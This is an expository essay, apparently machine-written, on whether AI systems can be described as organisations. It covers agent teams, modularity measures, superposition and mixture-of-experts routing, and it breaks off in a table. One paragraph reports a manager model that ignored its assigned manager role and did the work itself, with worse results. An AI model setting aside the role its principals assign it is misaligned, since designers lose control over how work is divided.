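# Describing the internal structure of AI systems in organisational terms

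## Organisational concepts and the AI systems they are used to describe

An organisational description of an AI system describes it as a set of parts that have roles, divide work, communicate and may be ranked. People apply such descriptions to very different things. Some describe teams of language models with job titles, and others describe groups of artificial neurons inside a single model, but both use terms like specialists, departments, managers, committees and messages.

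The organisational description is close to literal for Avalon-M1-Mini, a language model from General Reasoning. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) describe training it to work as a small firm. One copy of the model, the "CEO", reads the task, decides which jobs it needs and writes the job descriptions. It can hire and fire up to eight specialists, which are also copies of the model. The copies post on a message board and share files. They all run on the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so the Quantitative Analyst differs from the Data Engineer only in its input text and the tools the CEO gave it.

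Calling these copies a CEO and specialists yields predictions, because economists have theories about such arrangements. Bolton and Dewatripont's 1994 model of firms as communication networks showed that when processing information takes time and effort, the efficient network usually has a hub. Over the course of training, the CEO copies in software-building tasks increased the share of Lead Engineers among their hires from about 1% to 11%, and the lead became a hub. The other specialists read its working record 15 times as often as they read any other colleague's. Roy Radner's 1993 model predicts that managers will summarise their subordinates' work for the level above, and that prediction mostly failed. The CEO did treat the lead's record as its summary of the team, but the lead was the team's main builder. It made twice as many production calls as the other specialists and spent only 6.5%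 of its tool calls on coordination, compared with 31% for them.

The match with Bolton and Dewatripont is weaker evidence than it looks. A model trained on a lot of text about human companies may appoint a lead because companies do, regardless of communication costs, though the rise during training is some evidence against this. Still, a description that can be found wrong, as Radner's was, is more useful than a set of labels, and it can be found wrong only if its terms have fixed meanings.

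### The organisational terms

Specialisation means that a part handles some inputs or operations much more than others. Division of labour means that different parts make different contributions to one result. Either can occur without the other. Ten identical labourers who each dig a different stretch of one canal divide the labour without specialising. A French translator and a German translator with no client in common are specialised but do not divide labour between them.

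In *Wealth of Nations* (1776), Smith credited the division of labour with the greatest improvement in labour's productive powers, and used pin-making as his example. A worker new to the trade could hardly make one pin in a day, and certainly not twenty. Ten workers who split the operations between them made upwards of 48,000, or 4,800 each, according to Econlib's online text of the chapter, *Of the Division of Labor*. That is at least 240 times as many per worker, but the comparison overstates the gain from dividing the work, because the lone worker is untrained and the ten practise the trade daily. Comparisons between a team of AI agents and a single agent can also mix the effects of division of labour and training. *s³* (2026), a study of teams of small models, points out that the Avalon work trained no single agent on the same tasks.

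Communication is information that one part writes and another part reads and uses. An Avalon specialist can mute a channel on the message board, and a post that no teammate opens counts as output but not as communication.

In 1958, James March and Herbert Simon considered why organisations need so much coordination. People have limited attention, memory and capacity to compute, a condition called bounded rationality. As Waites (2026) summarises their argument in *Artificial Organisations*, organisations respond by dividing a problem into pieces small enough for one person to handle, sending each piece of information to whoever decides about it, and using structure to coordinate the pieces. Galbraith's *Organization Design* (1974) builds on Simon's account of cognitive limits to explain why the uncertainty of a task affects the form of the organisation. Routine work can run through a hierarchy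 whose channels carry little information. Uncertain work, in which one person's results keep changing what another should do, needs direct links between departments, spare resources or better information systems. All of this takes effort away from the task itself, and the share of a system's work spent coordinating its parts is its coordination cost.

The argument does not require an organisation's members to be human, which is one reason people apply it to machines. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute on AI as a social technology follows Simon in grouping bureaucracies, markets and language models together because each processes information by reducing a complicated reality to summaries that people can use.

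Hierarchy has four meanings, and arguments go wrong when a writer slides from one to another.

*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) uses "hierarchy" mainly to mean nesting. A hierarchy in this sense is a system of subsystems, each with subsystems of its own, down to a lowest level that the investigator chooses to treat as elementary. Cells, tissues and organs form such a hierarchy, as do the words, sentences and chapters of a book. This kind of hierarchy doesn't need anyone in charge. Simon used a separate term, "formal hierarchy", for systems in which each subsystem has a boss who answers to the boss above. He remarked that even in human organisations this exists only on paper, since people also deal with each other in many ways outside the lines of authority.

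Radner's managers illustrate aggregation, in which information is condensed further as it passes up to fewer members. The last meaning is timescale, where some parts act or change slowly and set the conditions for others that act fast. Zarov and colleagues gave their CEO a tool for waiting because many of its decisions have to follow hours of work by others. The four meanings often occur together in a company, where a head office contains divisions, commands them, receives their summaries and plans further ahead than they do. An AI system can have one without the others, so any description of it as "hierarchical" needs to specify which meaning applies.

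### Near decomposability and the two watchmakers

Describing a system as a set of departments assumes that it can be divided into them, at least roughly. Simon calls this condition near decomposability, meaning that the parts of a system interact much more strongly within themselves than with each other. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. The rooms are separated by good but imperfect insulation, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the cubicles within a room reach nearly the same temperature after a few hours, while the rooms still differ. After some days, the temperature is even throughout the building.

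This can be written as a matrix in which the entry $r_{ij}$ is the rate at which heat flows from cubicle $i$ to cubicle $j$ per degree of temperature difference. The entry is large when the two cubicles share a partition, small when a room wall separates them, and zero when they do not touch. Listing the cubicles room by room puts all the large entries in square blocks along the diagonal and leaves every entry outside the blocks below some small number $\varepsilon$. Each block therefore behaves almost independently of the others in the short run. In the long run it depends on the others only through their aggregate behaviour, so one thermometer per room is enough to describe the building.

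An organisational description, if it is right, allows the same simplification, since one can say what a department does without describing its members. Chirimuuta (2022), in *Artifacts and levels of abstraction*, traces the habit of explaining brains this way to engineering, where a designer can treat a module as a black box and attend only to its inputs and outputs. She worries that researchers take the simplification from modular machines and then forget how far the brain differs from them. Paul Cilliers objected more directly in his introduction to a reprint of Simon's *The architecture of complexity*. He wrote that connections that cut across the nesting have nonlinear effects, so nobody can predict in general how much they matter, and he called Simon's assumption that they matter little "a little optimistic". Neither objection undermines the definition of near decomposability, but both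 mean that it has to be measured in each system, and the result will depend on how small an $\varepsilon$ one requires.

Simon also had an argument for why complex systems should tend to be nested in the first place, and he put it as a parable. Two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, make watches of 1,000 parts. Whenever the telephone rings, whatever unfinished assembly is on the bench falls to pieces. Tempus puts his watches together in one run of 1,000 steps. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger subassembly, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. That makes 100 + 10 + 1 = 111 assemblies of ten pieces each. (The retelling in *Artificial Organisations*, a paper whose text Waites had his own multi-agent system draft, leaves out the middle level, which would give a watch of only 100 parts.)

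Simon compared the two men by multiplying three ratios, assuming a 1% chance of interruption at each step. Hora has to complete 111 times as many assemblies as Tempus. Tempus loses about 100 parts' worth of work per interruption and Hora about 5, a factor of 20 in Hora's favour. Tempus finishes about 44 attempts in a million, while Hora finishes nine in ten, which Simon rounded to a factor of 20,000. Tempus therefore needs 20 × 20,000 / 111, or about 3,600, times as long as Hora, which Simon gave as about 4,000 to 1.

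One can also calculate the expected number of steps directly. Let $q = 0.99$ be the chance that a step goes through, and let $E_n$ be the expected number of steps to complete an assembly of $n$ pieces. To finish, a watchmaker must first get $n-1$ pieces in place and then take one more step, and with probability $1-q$ that step fails and he starts again. Hence $E_n = E_{n-1} + 1 + (1-q)E_n$, and solving this from $E_0 = 0$ upwards gives

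$$E_n = \frac{q^{-n} - 1}{1 - q}.$$

For Tempus, with $n = 1000$, this comes to about 2,316,000 steps. For Hora, each assembly of ten takes about 10.57 steps, so the 111 assemblies take about 1,174. The ratio is roughly 2,000 to 1, half of Simon's.

The gap comes from the figure of 5. Hora loses about 5 steps when an attempt is interrupted, but Simon's multiplication in effect applies that figure to every attempt. Nine in ten of Hora's attempts are completed and take the full ten steps, so the average over all his attempts is about 9.6. The problem hardly arises for Tempus, since almost all his attempts are interrupted. Replacing 5 with 9.6 reduces the factor of 20 to about 10.5, and the two methods agree.

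Simon said that nobody should take the numerical estimate seriously, and the direct formula shows that it depends heavily on the interruption rate. If interruptions are ten times rarer, at 0.1% per step, Hora's advantage shrinks from a factor of 2,000 to about 1.5. With no interruptions, Hora is slower, taking 1,110 steps against 1,000. The argument still supports the conditional claim that nesting helps where disturbances destroy unfinished work and stable intermediate stages can save it. It is doubtful that training a neural network involves anything like the telephone calls that interrupt the watchmakers.

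### Inside a language model

Most of these systems are based on the transformer, which takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It does this through a series of layers, each of which does similar arithmetic with its own numbers. For every token, the network maintains a list of values, or vector, called the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result to it, so a later layer can use what any earlier layer added.

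Within a layer, attention heads move information between tokens. For the word "it", a head might put most of its attention weight on an earlier noun and copy information about that noun into the stream for "it". The layer's neurons then process each token separately. Each neuron is a simple unit that responds more or less strongly to a pattern in the stream.

Researchers would like to find identifiable contents, such as "this text is French" or "the subject is plural", in a network's activations (the values it computes along the way). A direction in the activations that stands for something identifiable is usually called a feature. Features need not line up with neurons. A network can store more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. A plane has room for only two directions at right angles, but three directions at 120 degrees to each other also work tolerably well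 if only one feature is active at a time. The features interfere with each other, because activity along one direction registers weakly along the others. Under superposition a single neuron takes part in many features, so it is hard to describe it as an employee with a particular job.

These contents are learned through gradient descent, not written in by hand. The network makes a prediction, a procedure calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the error, and all the weights are adjusted slightly in that direction. This process repeats many times. According to the essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, some of the internal summaries that training produces may not correspond to any human concept. A tidy description in terms of departments could therefore miss what the network is doing.

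### The four kinds of system

The enquiry into each kind of system that people describe in organisational terms depends on whether designers drew the boundaries between its parts or training produced them.

In a team of agents, the designers set the boundaries between parts. An agent is a running copy of a language model with its own instructions, tools and context (the text it can see when it produces its next output). Two copies with separate contexts are separate parts by design. Some designers also enforce roles through access rights. In Waites's document-writing system, the Corroborator checks a draft against the sources, while the Critic, which judges the argument, cannot open them. Other designers leave the roles open, as in *s³*, where teams consist of identical agents with no structure beyond the ability to send messages. The size of a team may also reflect a designer's choice. *s³*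 notes that Avalon's rewards penalise a CEO for hiring fewer specialists than its budget allows, so hiring eight is not evidence that the work needed eight.

A division of roles chosen by a designer may also fit the models badly. *Can AI Models Direct Each Other?* (2026) reports on a split between a manager model that plans and a worker model that acts. When the manager had access to the code, it read the files and drew its own conclusions instead of delegating, even though its instructions assigned it the manager role, and results got worse. The paper attributes this to training, which had taught the models to reason and act in one continuous session, whereas each role requires only one of the two.

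Mixture-of-experts models are a mixed case. In these models, a layer contains many parallel subnetworks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Designers set the number of experts and the boundaries between them, but training determines what each one handles, so the word "expert" implies a specialisation that the design does not guarantee. In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined three such models, with 64 or 128 experts in a layer, and found a small group that received most of the router's weight regardless of subject. They called this group a "standing committee". To be a candidate, an expert had to rank among the router's top choices in more than 80% of the nine subject areas tested, and the researchers kept the candidates whose rank was high and steady. Although the group does not meet or vote, this definition lets other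 researchers test whether another model has one.

In a dense network, every input passes through all the parameters. Designers specify the layers, heads and neurons, but any grouping of these into something like departments arises in training, and researchers have to find it. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) compared the neurons that matter for 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning. Tasks that draw on the same brain network in people tended to use overlapping neurons in the models, while tasks that draw on different networks used different neurons. The four domains came from neuroscience, so the result shows that those divisions fit the models, but not whether another set would fit better.

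*NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) goes further in its use of organisational terms. It finds a "division of labour" and a "hierarchical architecture" among groups of features in two dense models, with four levels from perceptual access up to social interaction. These levels are ordered by type of mental function and have little to do with authority. Showing whether the groups are also nested, or pass condensed information upwards, would require separate evidence.

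The residual stream in dense networks is the most obvious difficulty for Simon's picture of rooms and walls, because every layer is connected to it. Simon observed a comparable case in economies, where household consumption has strong links to most other sectors, and he had to loosen his notion of decomposability to accommodate it.

The remaining kind is a single model whose written reasoning reads like a discussion. Many current models write out their working before they answer. In some of this text, a proposed solution is followed by an objection, and two speakers seem to argue until the disagreement is resolved. No designer defined these speakers. Training shaped the text, but the only visible boundaries between speakers are in the wording, and it is an open question whether anything inside the network corresponds to them.

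### Where the idea came from

The comparison is older than any of these systems. Oliver Selfridge's *Pandemonium* (1959) described a pattern-recognition machine as rows of demons. The lowest demons hold the image, and those above them compute simple properties of it. Each demon in the next row represents a possible answer and shrieks louder the better the properties fit, and a decision demon at the top picks the loudest. The loudness of a shriek was a weighted sum of the properties, and the machine was meant to improve by adjusting the weights. Marvin Minsky extended the picture to the whole mind in *The Society of Mind* (1986), in which intelligence arises from large numbers of small processes that have no intelligence of their own. He called these processes agents, but they are much simpler than today's agents, each of which is an entire language model.

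Mark Fox drew on theories of organisation, where Selfridge and Minsky had borrowed only an image from social life. In *An Organizational View of Distributed Systems* (1981), he treated programs that run across several processors as analogous to human organisations, and applied management research on complexity and uncertainty to them. This use of the comparison is riskier and more informative, because a theory about when firms should centralise can turn out to be false of software, whereas it is hard to imagine what would refute the image of a crowd of demons.

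Researchers who follow Fox must first decide what counts as a part, because every later claim is about parts. They can then test whether the parts specialise, and next whether they divide labour, since specialists may not share a job. If the parts do share one, something has to pass between them, and the next step is to trace it. Researchers need to know those channels before they can look for a hierarchy and identify which of the four it is. The same tests apply to a single model that seems to argue with itself, but they are harder to carry out because its parts are the least certain. Teams of agents allow researchers to test organisational theory directly. The results help with the last step, checking which assumptions about human organisations still hold when the members are copies of one model or pieces of one network.

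## Deciding what counts as a part

Most AI systems have several kinds of component that could be treated as the members of an organisation. A mixture-of-experts model contains experts, attention heads and neurons, and in a team of agents, every agent contains such components too. These candidates differ in who drew their boundaries and whether they overlap.

| Candidate | Who drew the boundary | Overlap | What speaks for it |
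|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | The designers | Separate contexts, often the same weights | Anyone can read what goes in and out, or remove the agent |
| Speaker in written reasoning | The reader, from the wording | One network writes every speaker | The text moves between proposals and objections |
| Expert | The designers, though training decides what reaches it | Separate weights, shared residual stream | The router's choices show when it is in use |
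| Attention head | The designers | Separate weights, but several heads can share one job | Its attention weights show which tokens it draws on |
| Cluster of neurons | A clustering algorithm | Usually none, since each neuron goes into one group | Strong connections inside the group |
| Feature | A method that searches the activations | Features share neurons | Many respond to something a person can name |
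| Parameter component | A method that splits up the weights | Components add together in the same weights | Researchers can remove the idle ones and compare outputs |

What counts as a part depends partly on the question. Agents that run on the same weights are separate parts if the question is which agent received which message, but hardly separate if it is what knowledge each one has. The model's code defines the boundaries of experts and heads, but clusters, features and parameter components have no boundaries until a researcher applies a method, so any claim about them is partly a claim about the method.

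### Grouping neurons by their connections

The oldest of these methods treats the network as a graph, with neurons as points and connections as lines. Amer and Maul (2019), in *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks*, contrast two ways of dividing a graph. Graph partitioning, which computer scientists used for jobs like spreading work across processors, fixes the number of groups in advance and tries to cut as few lines as possible. It returns that many groups even if the graph has no real ones. Community detection, which comes from sociology, leaves the number of groups open and allows that the graph may not divide at all.

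Researchers often score a division by its modularity, $Q$. This is the fraction of connections that fall inside groups, minus the fraction one would expect there if the connections were random:

$$Q = \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{ij}\left(A_{ij} - \frac{k_i k_j}{2m}\right)\delta_{g_i g_j}$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is 1 if a line joins neurons $i$ and $j$ and 0 otherwise, $m$ is the number of lines, and $k_i$ is the number of lines at neuron $i$. The symbol $\delta_{g_i g_j}$ is 1 when both neurons belong to the same group and 0 otherwise. The term $k_i k_j / 2m$ is the random baseline, which keeps each neuron's number of lines fixed. Without it, putting every neuron in a single group would give the highest score, because every line would be inside that group.

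For example, in a network of two triangles joined by one line, six of the seven lines lie inside the triangles. Random rewiring would put half of all the lines there on average, so $Q = 6/7 - 1/2$, or about 0.36. Putting all six points into one group gives $Q = 1 - 1 = 0$.

$Q$ is easy to misread for two reasons. Its maximum for $g$ equal groups is $1 - 1/g$, so a score of 0.5 means perfect separation for two groups but not for ten, where the maximum is 0.9. Finding the division with the highest $Q$ is also NP-complete, so no known method solves it quickly for large graphs. Researchers use approximations instead, which can return different groups for the same network.

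### Two modules with one bit to exchange

An organisational description is about the work that parts do, but $Q$ describes only their wiring. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, tested whether a network's wiring is a guide to how its work is divided. They built small recurrent networks, which update their state over several time steps, out of two modules. Each module receives a picture of one handwritten digit. The network has to report one of the two digits, and which one depends on whether they are both odd, both even, or one of each. The task has an obvious division of labour, in which each module recognises its own digit and passes the other module a single bit indicating whether that digit is odd or even.

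The researchers controlled how far the wiring encouraged this. All possible connections exist inside a module, but only a fraction $p$ of the possible connections exist between the modules. With $n$ neurons in each module, there are $2n^2$ connections inside the modules and $2pn^2$ between them, counting both directions. The share inside is therefore $1/(1+p)$. Random rewiring would leave half of the connections inside, so

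$$Q = \frac{1}{1+p} - \frac{1}{2} = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1-p}{1+p}.$$

In the main experiment, each module had 25 neurons, enough to solve the task with little spare capacity. This allowed 625 connections in each direction.

| Fraction $p$ | Connections each way | $Q$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 625 | 0 |
| 0.18 | 112 | 0.35 |
| 0.11 | 69 | 0.40 |
| 0.01 | 6 | 0.49 |
| 0.0016 | 1 | 0.498 |

A network with $Q = 0.35$ scores about the same as the two triangles, but it has 112 connections each way between its halves to carry one bit. The score also hardly changes as the number of connections falls from six to one, even though this is where the channel gets really narrow.

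Béna and Goodman measured specialisation in three ways. For probing, they froze the trained network and trained a separate network to identify each digit from one module's state. A specialised module's state contains information about its own digit and little about the other. For ablation, they trained one readout on both modules together, silenced one module, and recorded which digit the readout could no longer identify. For correlation, they held one digit fixed, varied the other, and measured how similar the module's states remained.

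They put all three measures on the same scale. If $M(m,k)$ is the result for module $m$ and digit $k$, and $b$ is the result one would get with no relation between them, then

$$\bar{M}(m,k) = \frac{M(m,k) - b}{1 - b}, \qquad F^m = \bar{M}(m,0) - \bar{M}(m,1), \qquad F = \frac{|F^0 - F^1|}{2}.$$

Suppose a probe reads a module's own digit with 95% accuracy and the other module's digit with 90%, where guessing would give 10%. The normalised values are 0.94 and 0.89. If the probe gives the same results for the second module, $F$ is about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. The probe can read both digits from either module, although each module receives only one picture.

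On all three measures, specialisation was weak even above $Q = 0.4$ and rose sharply only as $Q$ approached its maximum of 0.5. A score of 0.35 is therefore compatible with almost no specialisation. In a preprint of the same title, first posted in 2021, Béna and Goodman also concluded that separate wiring does not guarantee separate functions unless the separation is extreme.

The likely reason is that nothing discourages a module from learning the other's digit once enough connections are available. When both modules saw both digits, they specialised only if each was too small to recognise two digits by itself. In densely connected networks, specialisation dropped as soon as the modules began to communicate, so the same module could count as a specialist at one step and a generalist at the next.

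The networks in this experiment are tiny, and Béna and Goodman acknowledge that $Q$ may not be the best measure of structure. Their measures also missed one arrangement that a manager would recognise. In networks where the modules competed to give the answer, one module often made most of the decisions while the other supplied context. The deciding module needed information about both digits, so it scored as unspecialised. Still, the experiment shows that neurons can form a tight group without having their own job. *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization*, a later study of recurrent networks with two predefined groups, supports the same conclusion. Its task had two independent memory channels, but the neurons responded to a mixture of both unless training explicitly reduced the information that the groups shared.

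### Looking for modules in trained networks

Béna and Goodman set the groups themselves by building their networks in two halves. When a network is built without such a division, researchers have to find the groups, and for some years they looked for them mainly in the weights.

In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) treated each network as a graph, connecting neurons in adjacent layers by edges weighted by the absolute value of the network weight between them. They divided the neurons into 12 groups, calculated the fraction of each group's connection weight that led outside the group, and added up the 12 fractions. This sum, the normalised cut, is low when the groups are well separated. In a network without structure, a random division into 12 equal groups sends about 11/12 of each group's weight outside it, so the sum is about 11. Their simplest networks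 scored between 10.2 and 10.4 before training.

Since this method always returns 12 groups, the researchers compared each network with versions whose weights had been shuffled within each layer. This shows how much of the score comes from having a few large weights among many small ones. Six large image classifiers, trained by other researchers, were all more clusterable than their shuffled versions. But an earlier paper using this approach, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), found that the result depended heavily on the training data. All of its networks trained on pictures of clothing were more clusterable than all 320 of their shuffles. Of ten networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, only one was more clusterable than all its shuffles, and five were *less* clusterable than every shuffle. The paper also called the trained networks "still rather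 monolithic in an absolute sense". Being more clusterable than a shuffle shows that training left some structure in the weights, which is a much weaker claim than near decomposability.

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) objected in *Are Neural Nets Modular?* that grouping neurons is the wrong way to study functions. A neuron can simply relay a signal, and two computations may pass through the same neuron but use entirely different weights.

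The researchers started from the function instead. They trained a network on a whole task, froze its weights, and chose one subtask. Then they trained a mask that keeps or deletes each weight, with a penalty for keeping weights that the subtask does not need. The mask cannot rescale weights, because doing so might build a new function instead of finding an existing one. The remaining weights are the module for that subtask. Masks for different subtasks may overlap, and the researchers could measure the overlap.

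In one experiment, a network learned to add or multiply two numbers. The two operations shared more weights near the input and output than in the middle, which is some evidence of separate modules. Another network had to compute $a+b$ and $c+d$ through separate inputs and outputs. A single adder could have handled both sums, but the network learned two. In a recurrent version, deleting every weight identified as necessary for the first sum reduced accuracy on that sum to 2% and left accuracy on the second at 100%. The location of the inputs and outputs predicted which tasks shared weights better than the similarity of the tasks did. An organisational chart drawn up by function would have wrongly shown this network's two adders as a single box marked "addition".

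The masks also have a weakness, because a researcher has to name the function before looking for it. If the researcher tests for addition, the method finds a set of weights sufficient for addition, but it can't identify functions the network uses that nobody thought to test for.

### What superposition does to boundaries

Superposition makes the problem worse. Suppose a model stores three features in a plane at 120 degrees to each other, and the plane's two axes are two neurons. "Legal text" is the direction $(0, 1)$, "French" is $(-0.87, -0.5)$ and "German" is $(0.87, -0.5)$. Silencing the first neuron leaves "legal text" unchanged but turns "French" and "German" into the same vector, $(0, -0.5)$. A researcher who ran only this test might call the first neuron the language department, although the second neuron contributes to all three features.

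A division that assigns each neuron to one part will split any feature that spreads across its boundaries. Simon's matrix, with its blocks along the diagonal, also requires each element to sit in exactly one block. Disjoint groups of neurons are still possible in principle, since a network could pack 5,000 features into each group of 1,000 neurons without any feature crossing into another group. But one would have to show this for the network in question, and the strength of the connections is not enough evidence on its own.

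One response is to treat features as the parts. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah (2022) compares a network's activations to a computer's memory. A program written as one giant function is hard to follow, but one whose memory can't be divided into meaningful variables is far harder. He concludes that understanding a network requires identifying its features, and that modularity then makes it easier. He concedes that "feature" is hard to define. If any function of the input counts, "car or cat" is as good a feature as "car".

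Features describe what a network represents, though, and an organisation chart should also cover who does the work. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, therefore divided up the weights themselves. They wrote each weight matrix $W$ in a small language model as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W \approx \sum_c \vec{U}_c \vec{V}_c^{\top}$$

Each piece, called a subcomponent, reads one direction in the incoming activations, $\vec{V}_c$, and writes one direction in the outgoing ones, $\vec{U}_c$. A matrix may have more pieces than rows or columns, so the pieces can overlap as superposed features do.

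Many sums of pieces would give the same matrix. Training favours those in which few pieces are needed for any one token, provided that any combination of the others can be removed without changing the output. Two pieces that cancel each other could be removed together without effect, although removing either one alone would change the output. Testing only the joint removal would therefore count both as unneeded. To prevent this, an adversarial search looks for the combination of removals that changes the output most, and training adjusts the pieces to reduce that change.

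The model has four layers and 67 million parameters. Its decomposition had about 10,000 pieces in use, and an average of 205 of them mattered at any one position in the text. Many of the pieces had roles that a person could name, such as responding to "and", "or" and "but".

The pieces often crossed the boundaries between the components the designers had defined. One attention head in the second layer looked like a standard "previous token head", which mostly attends to the token just before, but other heads in the layer did some of this too. Bushnaq and colleagues traced the behaviour to a pair of pieces spread across several heads. Removing the interaction between the two pieces destroyed attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had shown much of it. Describing this as the job of one head would have left out the other heads' part in it.

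The decomposition is far from exact. When the researchers ran the model on only the pieces marked as needed, it predicted about as well as the original model had 8 to 12% of the way through training. The idle pieces are also supposed to be removable in any combination. This roughly held when an adversary took 20 steps to search for a harmful combination, but failed badly when it took 160. The researchers argue that complete robustness would not be desirable anyway, but nobody yet has a complete list of the parts, even for a model this small.

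### Signs of a bad division

A division of an AI system into parts is suspect if it changes with the random seed, the threshold or the method, or if it doesn't help predict the effect of any intervention.

Researchers usually find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as sums of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. The features often change when the autoencoder is trained with a different seed, the arbitrary starting point of a training run. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries on the same model and data with different seeds. Only 30% of the features in a dictionary with 131,000 entries reappeared under another seed. Paulo and Belrose advise treating the features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than as the list the model really uses.

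*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) makes the instability of features between runs look less damaging. The features that reappeared carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and the model's predictions, while each unstable feature had little effect. In a synthetic test, the unstable features also turned out to be different descriptions of the same subspace, much as two runs may choose different axes for the same plane. In that case, a careful description would treat the plane as the part and leave its axes unnamed.

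Thresholds and other settings deserve the same check. Wang and colleagues' "standing committee" of experts might have different members at a cut-off other than 80%. Filan and colleagues repeated some of their clustering with 4, 7 and 10 groups and got similar results, though not with 2. Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of pieces available to their method by a factor of eight, and the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. They also tested transcoders, which use a dictionary of features to imitate a layer's computation. When they enlarged the dictionaries, the number of entries in use grew almost in proportion, because broad features split into narrower ones. A steady count is a good sign, though two runs could in principle find the same number of parts but not the same parts.

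Different methods, such as clustering and masking, may disagree about the same network, and a single method can also give a misleading result. Filan and colleagues sometimes got a nearly perfect score because the algorithm had split off a few neurons that were barely connected to anything. They reasonably discarded those networks and trained new ones, but anyone judging by the score alone would have thought the original networks were exceptionally modular.

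The most demanding test is whether the division helps to predict what happens when someone changes the system. Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, applied this test to three models of the Llama family. They linked pieces of each model that mattered for the same skills, then grouped them using community detection. Each community had its own mix of skills, but the mixes did not follow categories such as memory or social cognition. If the communities were departments, training the one that handles a skill should improve that skill more than training randomly chosen pieces of the same total size. Training the matching community changed the weights more than training random pieces did, but it gave no clear advantage in accuracy, and training the whole model worked best. The communities may still summarise which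 pieces matter for the same skills, but they are of little help in choosing which pieces to train.

Bushnaq and colleagues had more success on this test. They used their decomposition to rewrite by hand the part of their model involved in predicting emotions, and the model's behaviour changed as they intended. This was a single edit to a small model, but researchers need this sort of evidence for a list of parts before they ask what the parts specialise in.

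## Testing whether parts specialise

Specialisation is easiest to test in mixture-of-experts models, because the router's choices show which expert handled which token. Three studies from 2026 count against the common assumption that one expert handles medical text, another mathematics and another translation. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) calls this assumption the domain specialisation hypothesis. The three studies give conflicting accounts of what the experts do instead.

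### How a router assigns tokens to experts

A mixture-of-experts layer has $E$ experts in place of the single block of neurons in an ordinary layer. Its router has a vector of weights $w_i$ for each expert. Given a token with vector $x$, it computes a score $w_i \cdot x$ for each expert and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

$$g_i(x) = \frac{\exp(w_i \cdot x)}{\sum_{j=1}^{E} \exp(w_j \cdot x)}$$

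The router then keeps only the $k$ experts with the highest weights, which is called top-$k$ selection. If $T$ is the set of experts it keeps and $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$, the output of the layer is

$$y = \sum_{i \in T} g_i(x)\, E_i(x).$$

Suppose there are four experts, $k$ is 2 and the scores are 2, 1, 0 and −1. The weights are then 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. The layer adds 0.64 times the first expert's output to 0.24 times the second's, and does not run the other two on this token. Some models rescale the two remaining weights to add up to 1. Every layer has its own router and its own experts, so expert 17 in one layer has no special connection to expert 17 in the next.

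Without further pressure, routers tend to settle on a few experts and leave the rest undertrained. Designers usually prevent this through load balancing, often by adding a penalty for uneven use to the training objective. For a batch of $N$ tokens, a simplified version of the penalty is

$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{E}\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} g_i(x_n) - \frac{1}{E}\right)^2,$$

which is zero when every expert has an average weight of $1/E$. This controls how much work each expert gets but not what kind of work. Perfect topic specialists could have equal loads, and so could experts that received tokens at random.

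Balancing can still discourage specialisation if the batches are small. A small batch may contain only medical text, and balancing the load then means spreading medical tokens over all the experts. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) cites an experiment by Qiu and colleagues in which models trained this way used the same experts for every topic.

Some designs add shared experts, which process every token regardless of the router. DeepSeek-V2-Lite has two, plus 64 routed experts, of which the router picks six per token. The shared experts are meant to learn what all text has in common so that the routed experts can specialise.

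### Earlier evidence

Parallel parts can specialise without a router. *Branch Specialization* (Voss et al., 2021) examines image classifiers in which some layers are split into separate branches. AlexNet, an early example, had two branches only because its designers needed to fit it onto two graphics processors. In its first layer, one branch learned mainly black-and-white edge detectors and the other mainly colour detectors. Every image passes through both branches, so they specialise in the operations they perform rather than the images they process.

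The evidence from language models was less clear. In *Mixtral of Experts*, Jiang and colleagues (2024) examined Mixtral, a model with eight experts per layer, using the Pile, a collection of text from labelled sources such as ArXiv, GitHub and PubMed. They found no obvious relation between experts and topics, and concluded that routing followed syntax more closely. But the developers of OLMoE and DeepSeek-V3 reported that text from different domains used different experts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick think Mixtral was unusual because of how it was trained. It probably began as a dense model whose layers the developers copied to make the experts, a method called sparse upcycling.

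### Nine subjects, mostly the same experts

Wang, Xu and colleagues looked for their "standing committee" using MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, which they grouped into nine domains such as mathematics, biomedicine, and business and law. For each layer and domain, they averaged the router's weights over the questions and listed the $k$ experts with the highest averages. They compared the lists $A$ and $B$ of two domains by their Jaccard similarity, the number of experts on both lists divided by the number on either:

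$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Two lists of eight that share seven experts contain nine different experts in total, so their similarity is 7/9, or 0.78. Two random lists of eight from a pool of 64 share one expert on average, for a similarity of about 0.07. This chance level depends on the size of the lists and the pool, so it must be calculated separately for each model.

| Model | Experts per token | Similarity by chance | Overall similarity | Lowest similarity |
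|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 8 of 64 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
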